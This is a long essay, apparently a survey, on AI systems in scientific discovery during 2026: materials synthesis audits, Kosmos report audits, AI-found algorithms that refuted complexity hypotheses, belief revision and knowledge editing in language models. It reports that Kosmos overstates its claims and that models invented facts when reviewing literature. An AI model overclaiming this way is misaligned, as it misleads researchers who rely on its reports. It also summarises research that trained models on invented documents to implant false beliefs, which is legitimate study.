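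The journal *Nature* has since published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, now count 36 successes out of 57 targets. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and they reclassified four others as inconclusive after analysing the patterns by hand. Reviewers checked this new analysis. The correction also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. (These 36 successes are not the 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues counted, which left out seven partial successes and included two that people had helped to make.)

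The correction therefore withdraws the claim that critics attacked most strongly. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the two sides can agree on what a sample contains but classify it differently. They probably still disagree about some identifications, because Leeman and colleagues rejected 18 of the fits and the correction found only four cases inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats predicting a material, making it and confirming its identity as separate claims. On that view, the A-Lab showed that robots can run a long series of syntheses, but it is weaker evidence for the discovery of new materials.

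The A-Lab's failures illustrate the Duhem–Quine problem. The calculations behind the prediction were probably wrong for three of the 17 targets the lab did not make. In 11 cases the reaction was too slow, in one an ingredient evaporated, and in one the sample formed a glass instead of a crystal. The remaining target was predictably unstable. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets, by the team's own count. One of these was Mg₃NiO₄, the compound with the missing peak.

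### How selection changed the success rate

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test in November 2026, in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. A prediction counted as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 (9%) met this standard. The databases disagreed about the structure of one of these three, and the compound formed a different structure from the one predicted by the database it was taken from.

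The results of earlier tests had varied widely. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted, all previously unreported and with the predicted order. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's team did so well because it chose a family of compounds for which chemists already have a good sense of what will be stable.

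Their results show how a filter that takes little computation could help. A separate model uses a compound's formula to estimate how likely the compound is to be disordered. The estimate was above one half for at least 14 of the 34 targets, but for none of the three successes. Leaving out those 14 would have raised the success rate from 9% to 15%. This calculation uses results that are already known, so the filter needs to be tested on new compounds before anyone relies on that figure.

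### Two audits of Kosmos

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, makes claims of a different kind. It analyses a data set and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to do their own analysis or find their own sources. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

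| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than the rate for data analysis. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A typical discovery in its reports contains 25 statements, so on average about five would be wrong. When a statement about data was marked as supported, an expert had got the same answer from the same data, and new data might not show the same pattern.

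*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) reports an outside audit of three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed about radiation and cancer. The audit compared the genes Kosmos chose with thousands of genes or gene sets picked at random.

They rejected the hypothesis that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps to control damaged cells. The correlation was weakly negative, and 76% of random sets of five genes showed a correlation at least as strong. Even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence, because the data covered only four types of cell. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or its exact reverse would occur by chance one time in 12.

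Kosmos proposed a set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients' risks better than 98% of random gene sets did, but by another measure 37% of random sets performed at least as well.

The most successful claim was that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly certain other genes respond to radiation. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 types of breast cancer cell, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this claim well supported, but they tested it on the data Kosmos had used to find it. If those data cover 20,000 genes, about 78 would do as well as CDO1, and a system that searched them all would be almost certain to find one. Kosmos also drew on the literature when it chose the gene, which makes a chance result less likely, but the claim still needs a test on new cells. A second gene proposed in the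 same report, OGT, did no better than chance.

Kosmos has changed since these audits. Edison Scientific says the old version passed tasks to specialised agents with hand-made tools, whereas its 2026 models write the code they need. The 2025 accuracy rates may not apply to the current version.

### What is cheap to check

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. But a single scientific report contains claims of both sorts:

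| Claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives this result | Run it again | Whether it was the right calculation |
| The data show this pattern | Analyse the data independently | Whether new data show it too |
| An earlier paper found this | Read the paper | Whether the paper is right |
| One thing causes another | Change the supposed cause, and test rival explanations | Rivals that nobody has thought of |

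Rerunning code usually takes minutes. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs about 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one data analysis. AI systems can do much of this work, although they can misread a paper. In the Molecule.one project, the models invented facts when they analysed the literature. An experiment on living animals can take months, and faster software does little to shorten it.

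A discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 involves several of these checks. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed an unusual series of DNA repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anyone with the sequences can easily confirm that the repeats exist. Showing that they do something took laboratory work, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the system's function in nature is still unknown. Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026)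 reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that it had become controversial.

Causal claims are the hardest to check. Kosmos examined gene activity in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In ageing mice, the genes for proteins called flippases were less active in the neurons there. Flippases keep a certain molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. On the outer side, that molecule prompts the brain's immune cells to consume the neuron. The genes those immune cells need to consume other cells were also more active. Kosmos proposed that the loss of flippases leads to the loss of neurons.

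Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of mouse data and a similar one in human brains, so it is probably not an accident of one data set. They call it a new mechanism, but all three data sets show only that the changes occur together. Inflammation, for instance, might cause both. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to restore the flippases in ageing mice and see whether more neurons survive than in untreated mice of the same age.

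## From a verified result to a revised picture of the world

Once people accept a new result, they still have to work out what else it should change. For example, a whole number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9. A pupil can accept this rule on a teacher's word without seeing one of its consequences, that every rearrangement of the digits of 2,763 must also be divisible by 9. To understand why the rule holds, the pupil must also see that 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so each digit adds its own value to the remainder. This explains why the same test works for 3 and fails for 7.

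The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the same gap. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, point out that the certification in November gave mathematicians public grounds for accepting the theorem. It was separate work to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead.

### Belief revision

AI researchers often use the term "world model" for the connected body of beliefs that a person, a field or an AI system uses to explain, predict and act. The best-known theory of how such beliefs should change comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published *On the Logic of Theory Change* in 1985. They represent a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything its members imply, and they define three operations:

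- **Expansion**, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, gives up p, together with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p but keeps the beliefs consistent. It first gives up "not p" and then adds p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

A person should give up no more beliefs than necessary, but logic alone often doesn't settle which ones to drop. Suppose you believe that a shop opens every Sunday and that today is Sunday, and you find the shop closed. You have to drop one of the two beliefs. Gärdenfors and Makinson later proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", or how reluctant a person is to give them up, and dropping the less entrenched belief first.

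### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

Computer scientists had to make a choice of this kind in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had not lowered either exponent by any fixed amount, and according to two hypotheses, no algorithm ever would. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) counted them among the "three main hypotheses" of fine-grained complexity, the study of how fast the best algorithm for each problem can be.

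Researchers used reductions to derive lower bounds from these hypotheses. A lower bound is a claim that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns each case of A into cases of B, so a fast algorithm for B also gives a fast one for A. Therefore, if A is hard, B must be hard too.

Both hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted them with algorithms that take O(n^1.9992) and O(n^2.9995) steps. An internal Anthropic model had found the central algorithm while working without human input on a different task, improving some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it, and Claude later checked the main results in Lean. The gain has no practical value yet. Even ignoring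 the enormous constant factors, a list would need about 2^1250, or 10^376, numbers before n^1.9992 was half of n².

The algorithm computes N²/√D selected entries of the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Calculating those entries one by one takes about N²√D steps, and calculating all N² entries of the product takes about N². The new method takes O(N²/D^0.063) steps, which is less than one per entry of the full product. It saves time by following only the branches of a recursive calculation that are needed for at least one selected entry.

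The same task amounts to finding which edges of a certain kind of network lie in a triangle. Researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to such triangle problems to show that the triangle problems were hard. Combined with a fast algorithm for the triangle problems, the same reductions gave fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

The algorithm therefore showed that 3SUM could not both be hard and reduce to the triangle problem. The hardness hypothesis had to be abandoned because it was an extrapolation from failed attempts, while the reduction was a proved theorem. Verifying the algorithm also mattered, because a reader could reasonably have kept both beliefs and suspected a mistake in an unchecked manuscript.

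### What became of the lower bounds

The third main hypothesis fell later the same month. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) said roughly that testing whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be satisfied takes close to 2ⁿ steps, the time needed to try every assignment. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute it, along with a weaker version called ETH. The refutations affected lower bounds in different ways:

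| Lower bound | What supported it | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance takes about n³ steps | Equivalence with shortest paths | False, since O(n^2.9995) steps are enough |
| Finding three points on a line takes about n² steps | 3SUM | Unsupported, but nobody has a faster algorithm |
| Steering a rod past n obstacles takes about n² steps | 3SUM | Supported by a hypothesis about arithmetic progressions |
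| Finding a dominating set of k points takes about nᵏ steps | SETH and the orthogonal vectors conjecture | Supported by the orthogonal vectors conjecture alone |
| A distance oracle with very fast queries takes about n² steps per update | A conjecture about matrix products, now partly refuted | Weaker: the rest of the conjecture still rules out O(n^1.87) |
| Tracking reachability takes at least a fixed power of n | 3SUM, among others | Weaker without any hypothesis: at least about (log n / log log n)² |

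Tree edit distance measures how many changes turn one branching structure into another, and biologists use it to compare folded RNA molecules. It belongs to a group of problems that reduce to shortest paths and vice versa. In *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown that either all of the first members of this group have algorithms faster than n³ by a fixed power or none do, so a single fast algorithm made every lower bound in the group false.

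The problem of finding three points on a line is different, because the known reduction goes only one way. A fast algorithm for this problem would also solve 3SUM quickly, but a fast 3SUM algorithm doesn't help find the points. The old lower bound might still be true, but we no longer have the main reason for believing it.

The 1985 theory is less helpful here because the set K doesn't record why a person holds each belief. Nothing in the new result contradicts the lower bound for points on a line, so the theory allows a person to keep believing the bound. Later versions avoid this by starting from a "belief base", a smaller set of beliefs that have support of their own. Removing a belief from the base also removes every belief that only it supported. Computer scientists reasoned this way when they declared the problem open, and they could do so because their papers state which hypothesis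 each lower bound uses.

In *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Fischer (2026) found new support for many of the geometric lower bounds, partly to help colleagues who were due to teach them that semester. One example is the problem of moving a rod through small holes in three parallel, equally spaced walls. The holes are at whole-number positions, and the rod is so long that it has to pass through all three walls at once. It fits only if one hole in each wall lies on the same straight line. The positions a, b and c of these holes must then satisfy a + c = 2b, which is a form of 3SUM. Fischer adds more walls. With four, the rod can pass through holes at positions 5, 7, 9 and 11, because these numbers are equally spaced. A fast algorithm for the rod problem would therefore also quickly find four equally spaced numbers in a set. According to a hypothesis that Fischer and others published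 earlier in 2026, no algorithm can do this for sets drawn from the numbers 1 to N in fewer than about N² steps.

Fischer's method doesn't cover three points on a line, because the reduction for that problem never used the walls. The new hypothesis, like the old one, rests on the lack of a much faster algorithm. Fischer gives one reason to expect the new hypothesis to last longer. Methods based on matrix multiplication suit problems that combine three quantities, and nobody has extended them usefully to four.

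The dominating set problem is to find k points of a network such that every other point is linked to at least one of them. Its lower bound needed no repair, because researchers had already derived it from a second conjecture, which the October results do not refute. That conjecture concerns the problem of choosing one vector of zeros and ones from each of k lists so that, at every position, at least one chosen vector has a zero.

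Other lower bounds survived in a weaker form. A distance oracle is a data structure that answers questions about distances in a changing network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the part of a conjecture that had put the time for an update near n², but not the part that rules out n^1.87. In *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*, Ko (2026) proved a lower bound for one basic problem without any hypothesis, then used existing reductions to extend it to many others, including keeping track of which points of a network can be reached from which others as links are added. The new bound, (log n / log log n)², is much smaller than the old conditional ones. For a billion points, it is about 37, while even the square root of n is about 32,000.

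Some researchers have instead turned to a weaker hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes one that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990, under which no algorithm can test every formula of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of L below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are not fast enough to refute this, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains. But a weaker hypothesis doesn't automatically support every conclusion drawn from ETH. One of those conclusions concerned a k × k grid in which you must choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. Trying all the choices takes kᵏ attempts, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better. It is now open whether 2^O(k) steps are enough.

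The refutations also weaken the case for hypotheses that still stand. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and you think that if it were false, experts would have had a 90% chance of finding the faster algorithm it rules out by now. Their failure to find one raises your belief to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%. If the events of October convince you that experts would have had only a 50% chance, the same failure raises it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

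False hypotheses can also misdirect research. Fischer describes hypotheses as signposts that show researchers where not to look. In Scientific American, Melanie Matchett Wood said that people's belief in Erdős's conjecture had probably limited their progress on the unit distance problem.

### Theorems that had waited for the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required mathematicians to give up very little, since most already expected the hypothesis to be true. In terms of the 1985 theory, the proof was an expansion. Many papers had proved statements of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then T". Adding the hypothesis to the accepted results makes each T an accepted result, without any change to the old proofs.

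For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/log t by less than √x log x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. This bound is now proven without assuming the hypothesis. For x = 10²⁴, it allows an error of about 2.2 trillion in a count of about 18 sextillion primes.

The effect on other results depends on which version of the hypothesis they assumed and on what else supported them:

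- Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers, also from 1976, assumed the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The Lean proof covers that version, so the test no longer depends on an assumption. Computer scientists had known since 2002 that some test with a polynomial running time exists, from a slower method that assumed nothing.
- Christopher Hooley's theorem of 1967 concerns how often the decimal expansion of 1/p takes the full p − 1 digits to repeat, as 1/7 does. It assumed the hypothesis for a larger family of functions, so the proof for Dirichlet L-functions does not make it unconditional.
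- J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the integral of 1/log t is sometimes below the number of primes, although it is above it in every table. He gave one argument in case the Riemann hypothesis is true and another in case it is false, so his theorem needed no revision.

### Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the original proof, so it may seem odd to say that anyone knows the theorem because of it. Philosophers first debated this kind of case after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. A computer had checked well over a thousand arrangements for them, too many to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof:

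1. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. People believe that part because they have evidence that the machine and its program are reliable, and this evidence comes from experience.
4. So anyone who accepts the theorem as proved must allow experience a role in mathematical proof.

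Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius, Simon, who proves many theorems in ways that other mathematicians can follow, so they come to trust him. Simon then announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and mathematicians begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appeals to a computer were logically similar.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof and doesn't determine whether something is a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Others pointed out that long calculations by hand also depend on the reliability of whoever does them. These replies weaken Tymoczko's claim that the meaning of proof changed, but they don't remove his third step, because people still need evidence that the new way of checking works.

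Tyler Burge challenged that step in *Computer Proof, A Priori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). When mathematicians write a long proof by hand, they rely on memory for the earlier lines, but memory only preserves the content of those lines and adds no premises about memory to the proof. Burge thinks other people's words, and in some cases a computer's output, can do the same. A person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons for doubt. Knowledge gained this way can be as independent of experience as the original proof.

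The exception matters a great deal for AI because language models often write fluent proofs that are wrong, which is a strong reason to doubt any particular one. The kernel bugs of 2026 are a weaker reason to doubt a formal proof. People answered that doubt by repairing the kernel and comparing several checkers, which both provide evidence from experience. So even if Burge is right in general, the case for trusting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is partly empirical, as Tymoczko would have said. It is still much stronger than a reader's word, since even a very careful reader would miss errors in a proof that long.

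John Hardwig was more interested in how people depend on one another. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked the whole experiment. He considered three possible conclusions: nobody knew the result, the group knew it although no member did, or a person can know something without having the evidence for it. He rejected the first. He thought the second might be easier to accept than the third, because it keeps the idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it. In 1991 he added that such knowledge requires trusting people's honesty as well as their skill.

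The Riemann hypothesis fits this description. Number theorists vouched for the definition of the zeta function, programmers for the checkers and logicians for the consistency of Lean's rules, and few people could judge all three. It doesn't matter whether Claude or Alpöge is honest, because the files are public and their source doesn't affect the checks. A reader who doesn't run the checks has to trust the people who did, but for the reported results to be wrong, dozens of volunteers would have had to make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

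Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a written proof doesn't by itself make mathematicians confident in a theorem. A theorem becomes trusted if it survives while colleagues retell the argument, look for simpler versions, generalise it and use it in their own work. They concluded that formal proofs of a computer program's correctness would never earn the same trust, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to retell.

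Later experience with software has gone against this prediction. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. One compiler, CompCert, had a formal proof of correctness for most of its parts. After its developers fixed some mistakes in the unverified parts, the researchers ran tests for six years of processor time without finding a case where it produced wrong code. CompCert was more reliable than its rivals even though hardly anyone had read the proof.

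De Millo and colleagues were right that a theorem needs people who discuss and use it. But with a formal proof, people can discuss the statement, the definitions and the consequences and leave the steps to the kernel. Mathematicians did this with the Riemann hypothesis within days. People can therefore know that a theorem is true without reading its proof, provided that they have checked its statement and have good evidence that the checkers are reliable, but the unread proof doesn't explain to them why the theorem is true.

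Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, separates two obstacles to an explanation. In the four-colour proof, people could follow any single step, but there were too many steps to follow them all. With a language model, people also can't see how the system arrived at its idea. Once the proof is written down, only the first obstacle remains, since readers can understand a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

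### Turning proofs into explanations

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, thought that mathematicians should judge progress by how far it advances human understanding. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) describes what happened when he neglected this. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the subject, although plenty of good questions remained. Some had heard that Thurston was solving its remaining problems, and his papers gave results without explaining the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching others his way of thinking, and that subject grew.

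What happened with foliations could happen again on a much larger scale with AI systems. Hadari and Koberda write that OpenAI released more than 700 papers in October, much faster than mathematicians could absorb them, and that many mathematicians responded by organising seminars and writing their own explanations.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has imagined a library that contains every proof. In a sense mathematicians already have one, because a short program could list all possible texts in order of length and keep those that Lean accepts. But a visitor would understand no more mathematics just by walking in, and would still have to choose a question, find the right book and learn from it. Hadari and Koberda report that Litt also argues that institutions have treated mathematical writing as a sign of both progress and the writer's expertise, and that they now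 have to separate the two.

People can turn an AI proof into something others can learn from, as they did with the unit distance problem. In their companion paper, Alon and colleagues rewrote the model's argument so that a small example with six primes shows why the necessary fields exist. Bloom, a co-author, wrote that people still played a vital part in discussing the proof, improving it and exploring its consequences. People can rewrite formal proofs too. Moradifam notes that Sothanaphan turned the Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 into ordinary mathematical prose.

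Rewriting a result can also reveal new consequences. The algorithm that Anthropic shared with Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked only if the matrix entries to be calculated were specified in advance. They worked out a version that prepares the matrices first and then calculates any entry on request. This version refuted three further conjectures about matrix products, including the one that the lower bound for distance oracles depends on.

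Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accepted a smaller gain in speed for a clearer argument. They calculate each entry of a matrix product by combining six products from a shared pool and subtracting one private product, used only for that entry. For a chosen whole number k, a block of k × 6^(k−1) entries shares a pool of 6ᵏ products. With k = 81, the pool is only about 7% as large as the block, because each shared product serves 81 entries. Entries that aren't needed require no private product, so a reader can see where the saving comes from. Karingula and Lovett developed this proof with a large group of AI agents and finished it by 14 October, which shows that AI systems can help with explanations as well as discoveries.

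The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank quickly too. On 25 November, five days after the original release, a version about 230 times shorter appeared, with 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, confirmed it by computer and discussed the argument in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At one minute per line, reading the short version would take less than eight months of full-time work, compared with some 145 years for the original. But a shorter formal proof isn't always clearer, since one line can call a tactic that carries out a long calculation. Readers also need an exposition that identifies the steps containing the main ideas.

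### Whether language models update the consequences

An AI system that learns of a new result must also work out what follows from it. A user can put the result in the prompt, or developers can add it by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because its weights still reflected older text, Claude told John D. Cook in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was open. Experiments show that changing the weights often changes the answer to one question but not to related ones.

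Some of the first tests used knowledge editing, which alters a small part of a model to replace a single fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they rephrased the question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tested whether such edits also changed related facts. For example, an edit that makes one person another's son should also change the model's answer about the son's siblings. Across 5,000 edits, the editing methods often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

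Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found a similar failure in the same year with questions that combine several facts. After an edit that replaced the British prime minister, models could name the new one but often failed to name the new prime minister's spouse. They did much better when the new facts were kept in a separate memory they could consult.

Even ordinary training can teach a model a fact without its immediate consequences. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could not then identify the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, although they could when the statement was in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a related gap with real people, correctly identifying a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

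In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues connected these failures with the theory of belief revision. They point out that the right answer after an edit is often unclear, because the new fact alone doesn't determine which other beliefs to give up. So they built an artificial world in which probability theory determines how confident a perfectly rational agent should be after each change. The edited model's confidence in related statements often didn't match the rational agent's.

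Work from 2025 is more encouraging. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same information either in the prompt or through training. The models usually made reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt, but training worked better once the researchers had a model write out such inferences and added them to the training data. In *New News* (2025), Core Francisco Park and colleagues likewise found that models absorbed news better when they trained on questions and answers they had written about it.

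In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deep such changes go by training models on many invented documents that treated a false claim as common knowledge. The models often used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, much as they would a real fact. Editing a small part of the model did not have this effect, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile. Training can therefore spread a new claim, true or false, widely through a model's beliefs, but this seems to require many documents that spell out the claim's connections.

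The events of October 2026 would make a harder test. A model that learns of the 3SUM algorithm should answer that tree edit distance also has a faster algorithm, that nobody knows whether there is one for finding three points on a line, and that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open. Tests like the one by Cohen and colleagues check which facts change and which stay the same, so they would not show whether a model had become suitably uncertain about the three-points problem.

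AI agents that store results outside their weights also need to keep track of what supports each result. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on error-correcting codes, agents saved reviewers' corrections in a shared library as if they were established lemmas. If the agents recorded each entry's source and dependencies, they could find and withdraw every conclusion that used a given entry.

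## Whether finding and checking are separate bottlenecks

AI has not sped up every stage of research equally. A bottleneck is the stage that limits how fast the whole process runs. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month gets at most ten results a month, however many ideas it has. How much AI speeds up discovery therefore depends on which stage is the bottleneck, and on whether changing one stage also affects the others.

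### A model of throughput

Suppose AI systems in some field produce 100 claims a month and people can check only 10 of them. The other 90 join a queue. Tripling the capacity to check would triple the number of claims checked each month, but producing ten times as many claims would only make the queue grow faster. In general, if G claims arrive each month and people can check C, they check min(G, C).

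Some of the checked claims will turn out to be false. If a share p of all claims is true and the checks never give a wrong verdict, the field gains p × min(G, C) true results a month:

| Change | Claims produced | Claims checked | Share true | True results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Ten times as many claims | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Three times as much checking | 100 | 30 | 20% | 6 |
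| Three times the share of true claims | 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Better generation can therefore ease the checking bottleneck even if people check claims exactly as before. Extra claims also help if the AI system can rank them by promise, because people can check the top ten of 1,000 instead of ten at random. If the system supplies a certificate with each claim, every check takes less time and C rises. The two stages are separate bottlenecks only when generation changes neither the quality of the claims nor the time needed to check them.

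### Problems with answers that are easy to check

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring a large number, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives Sudoku.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is the problem of deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols in a standard logical system, where the proof is the certificate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers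 are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved this.

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues that people draw too broad a lesson from this. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

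One reply is that customers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can require a short proof that a program halts and reject any program that comes without one. How hard something is to check can depend on what its maker supplies with it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also supplies the primes, this can be confirmed quickly.

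| Task | Producing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| The two prime factors of a 2,000-digit number | Practically impossible | Multiply them |
| A program that halts | Trivial | No method works for every program, but a supplied proof can settle it |
| A working attack on a program | May take months | Run it |
| A program that resists every attack | Hard | Requires ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of |
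| A compound that slows a disease | A model can suggest one in minutes | Requires experiments, and eventually trials in patients |

Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends the argument to everyday life. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that checking is usually easy enough for people to delegate work safely. Wentworth expects that most of the goods in an ordinary home have flaws their owners never noticed. This suggests that people often accept work they have not properly checked. It doesn't show that building a better refrigerator is easier than finding the faults in an existing one, which is the comparison that matters for Christiano's view.

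Each side is right about a different kind of task. Checking is easier than finding when the answer is an object that can be tested directly, such as a counterexample. It can be as hard as finding, or harder, when the claim is that something never goes wrong and no proof is supplied. A formal proof also makes a general theorem easy to check, but it can't establish a claim about a drug or show that a formal statement matches an informal question.

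### The gap in language models

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measured a version of it by having a model answer each question many times, score its own answers and keep the ones it rated highly. The gap is how much more accurate the kept answers are than the full set. Suppose a model gets 40% of answers right, and keeps 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 73% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is 33 percentage points. A model that keeps right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing from checking, so its gap is zero. In the paper's experiments, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. The gap was close to zero on trivia questions.

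Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight small open models on sentences that stated them. At each stage of training, they asked the models either to supply the fact or to judge a proposed version of it. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and with enough training the gap usually closed. The gap reopened when the models then trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to state the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

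The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Song and colleagues' study, models judged their own answers, and a model that lacks a fact will tend to produce a wrong answer that it also rates as plausible. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested answers that the models hadn't written.

GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. Recognition and recall both became reliable earliest for share prices, which people write about a great deal, and next for basketball scores. For winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone discusses after the draw, recall did not fully catch up with recognition in any year.

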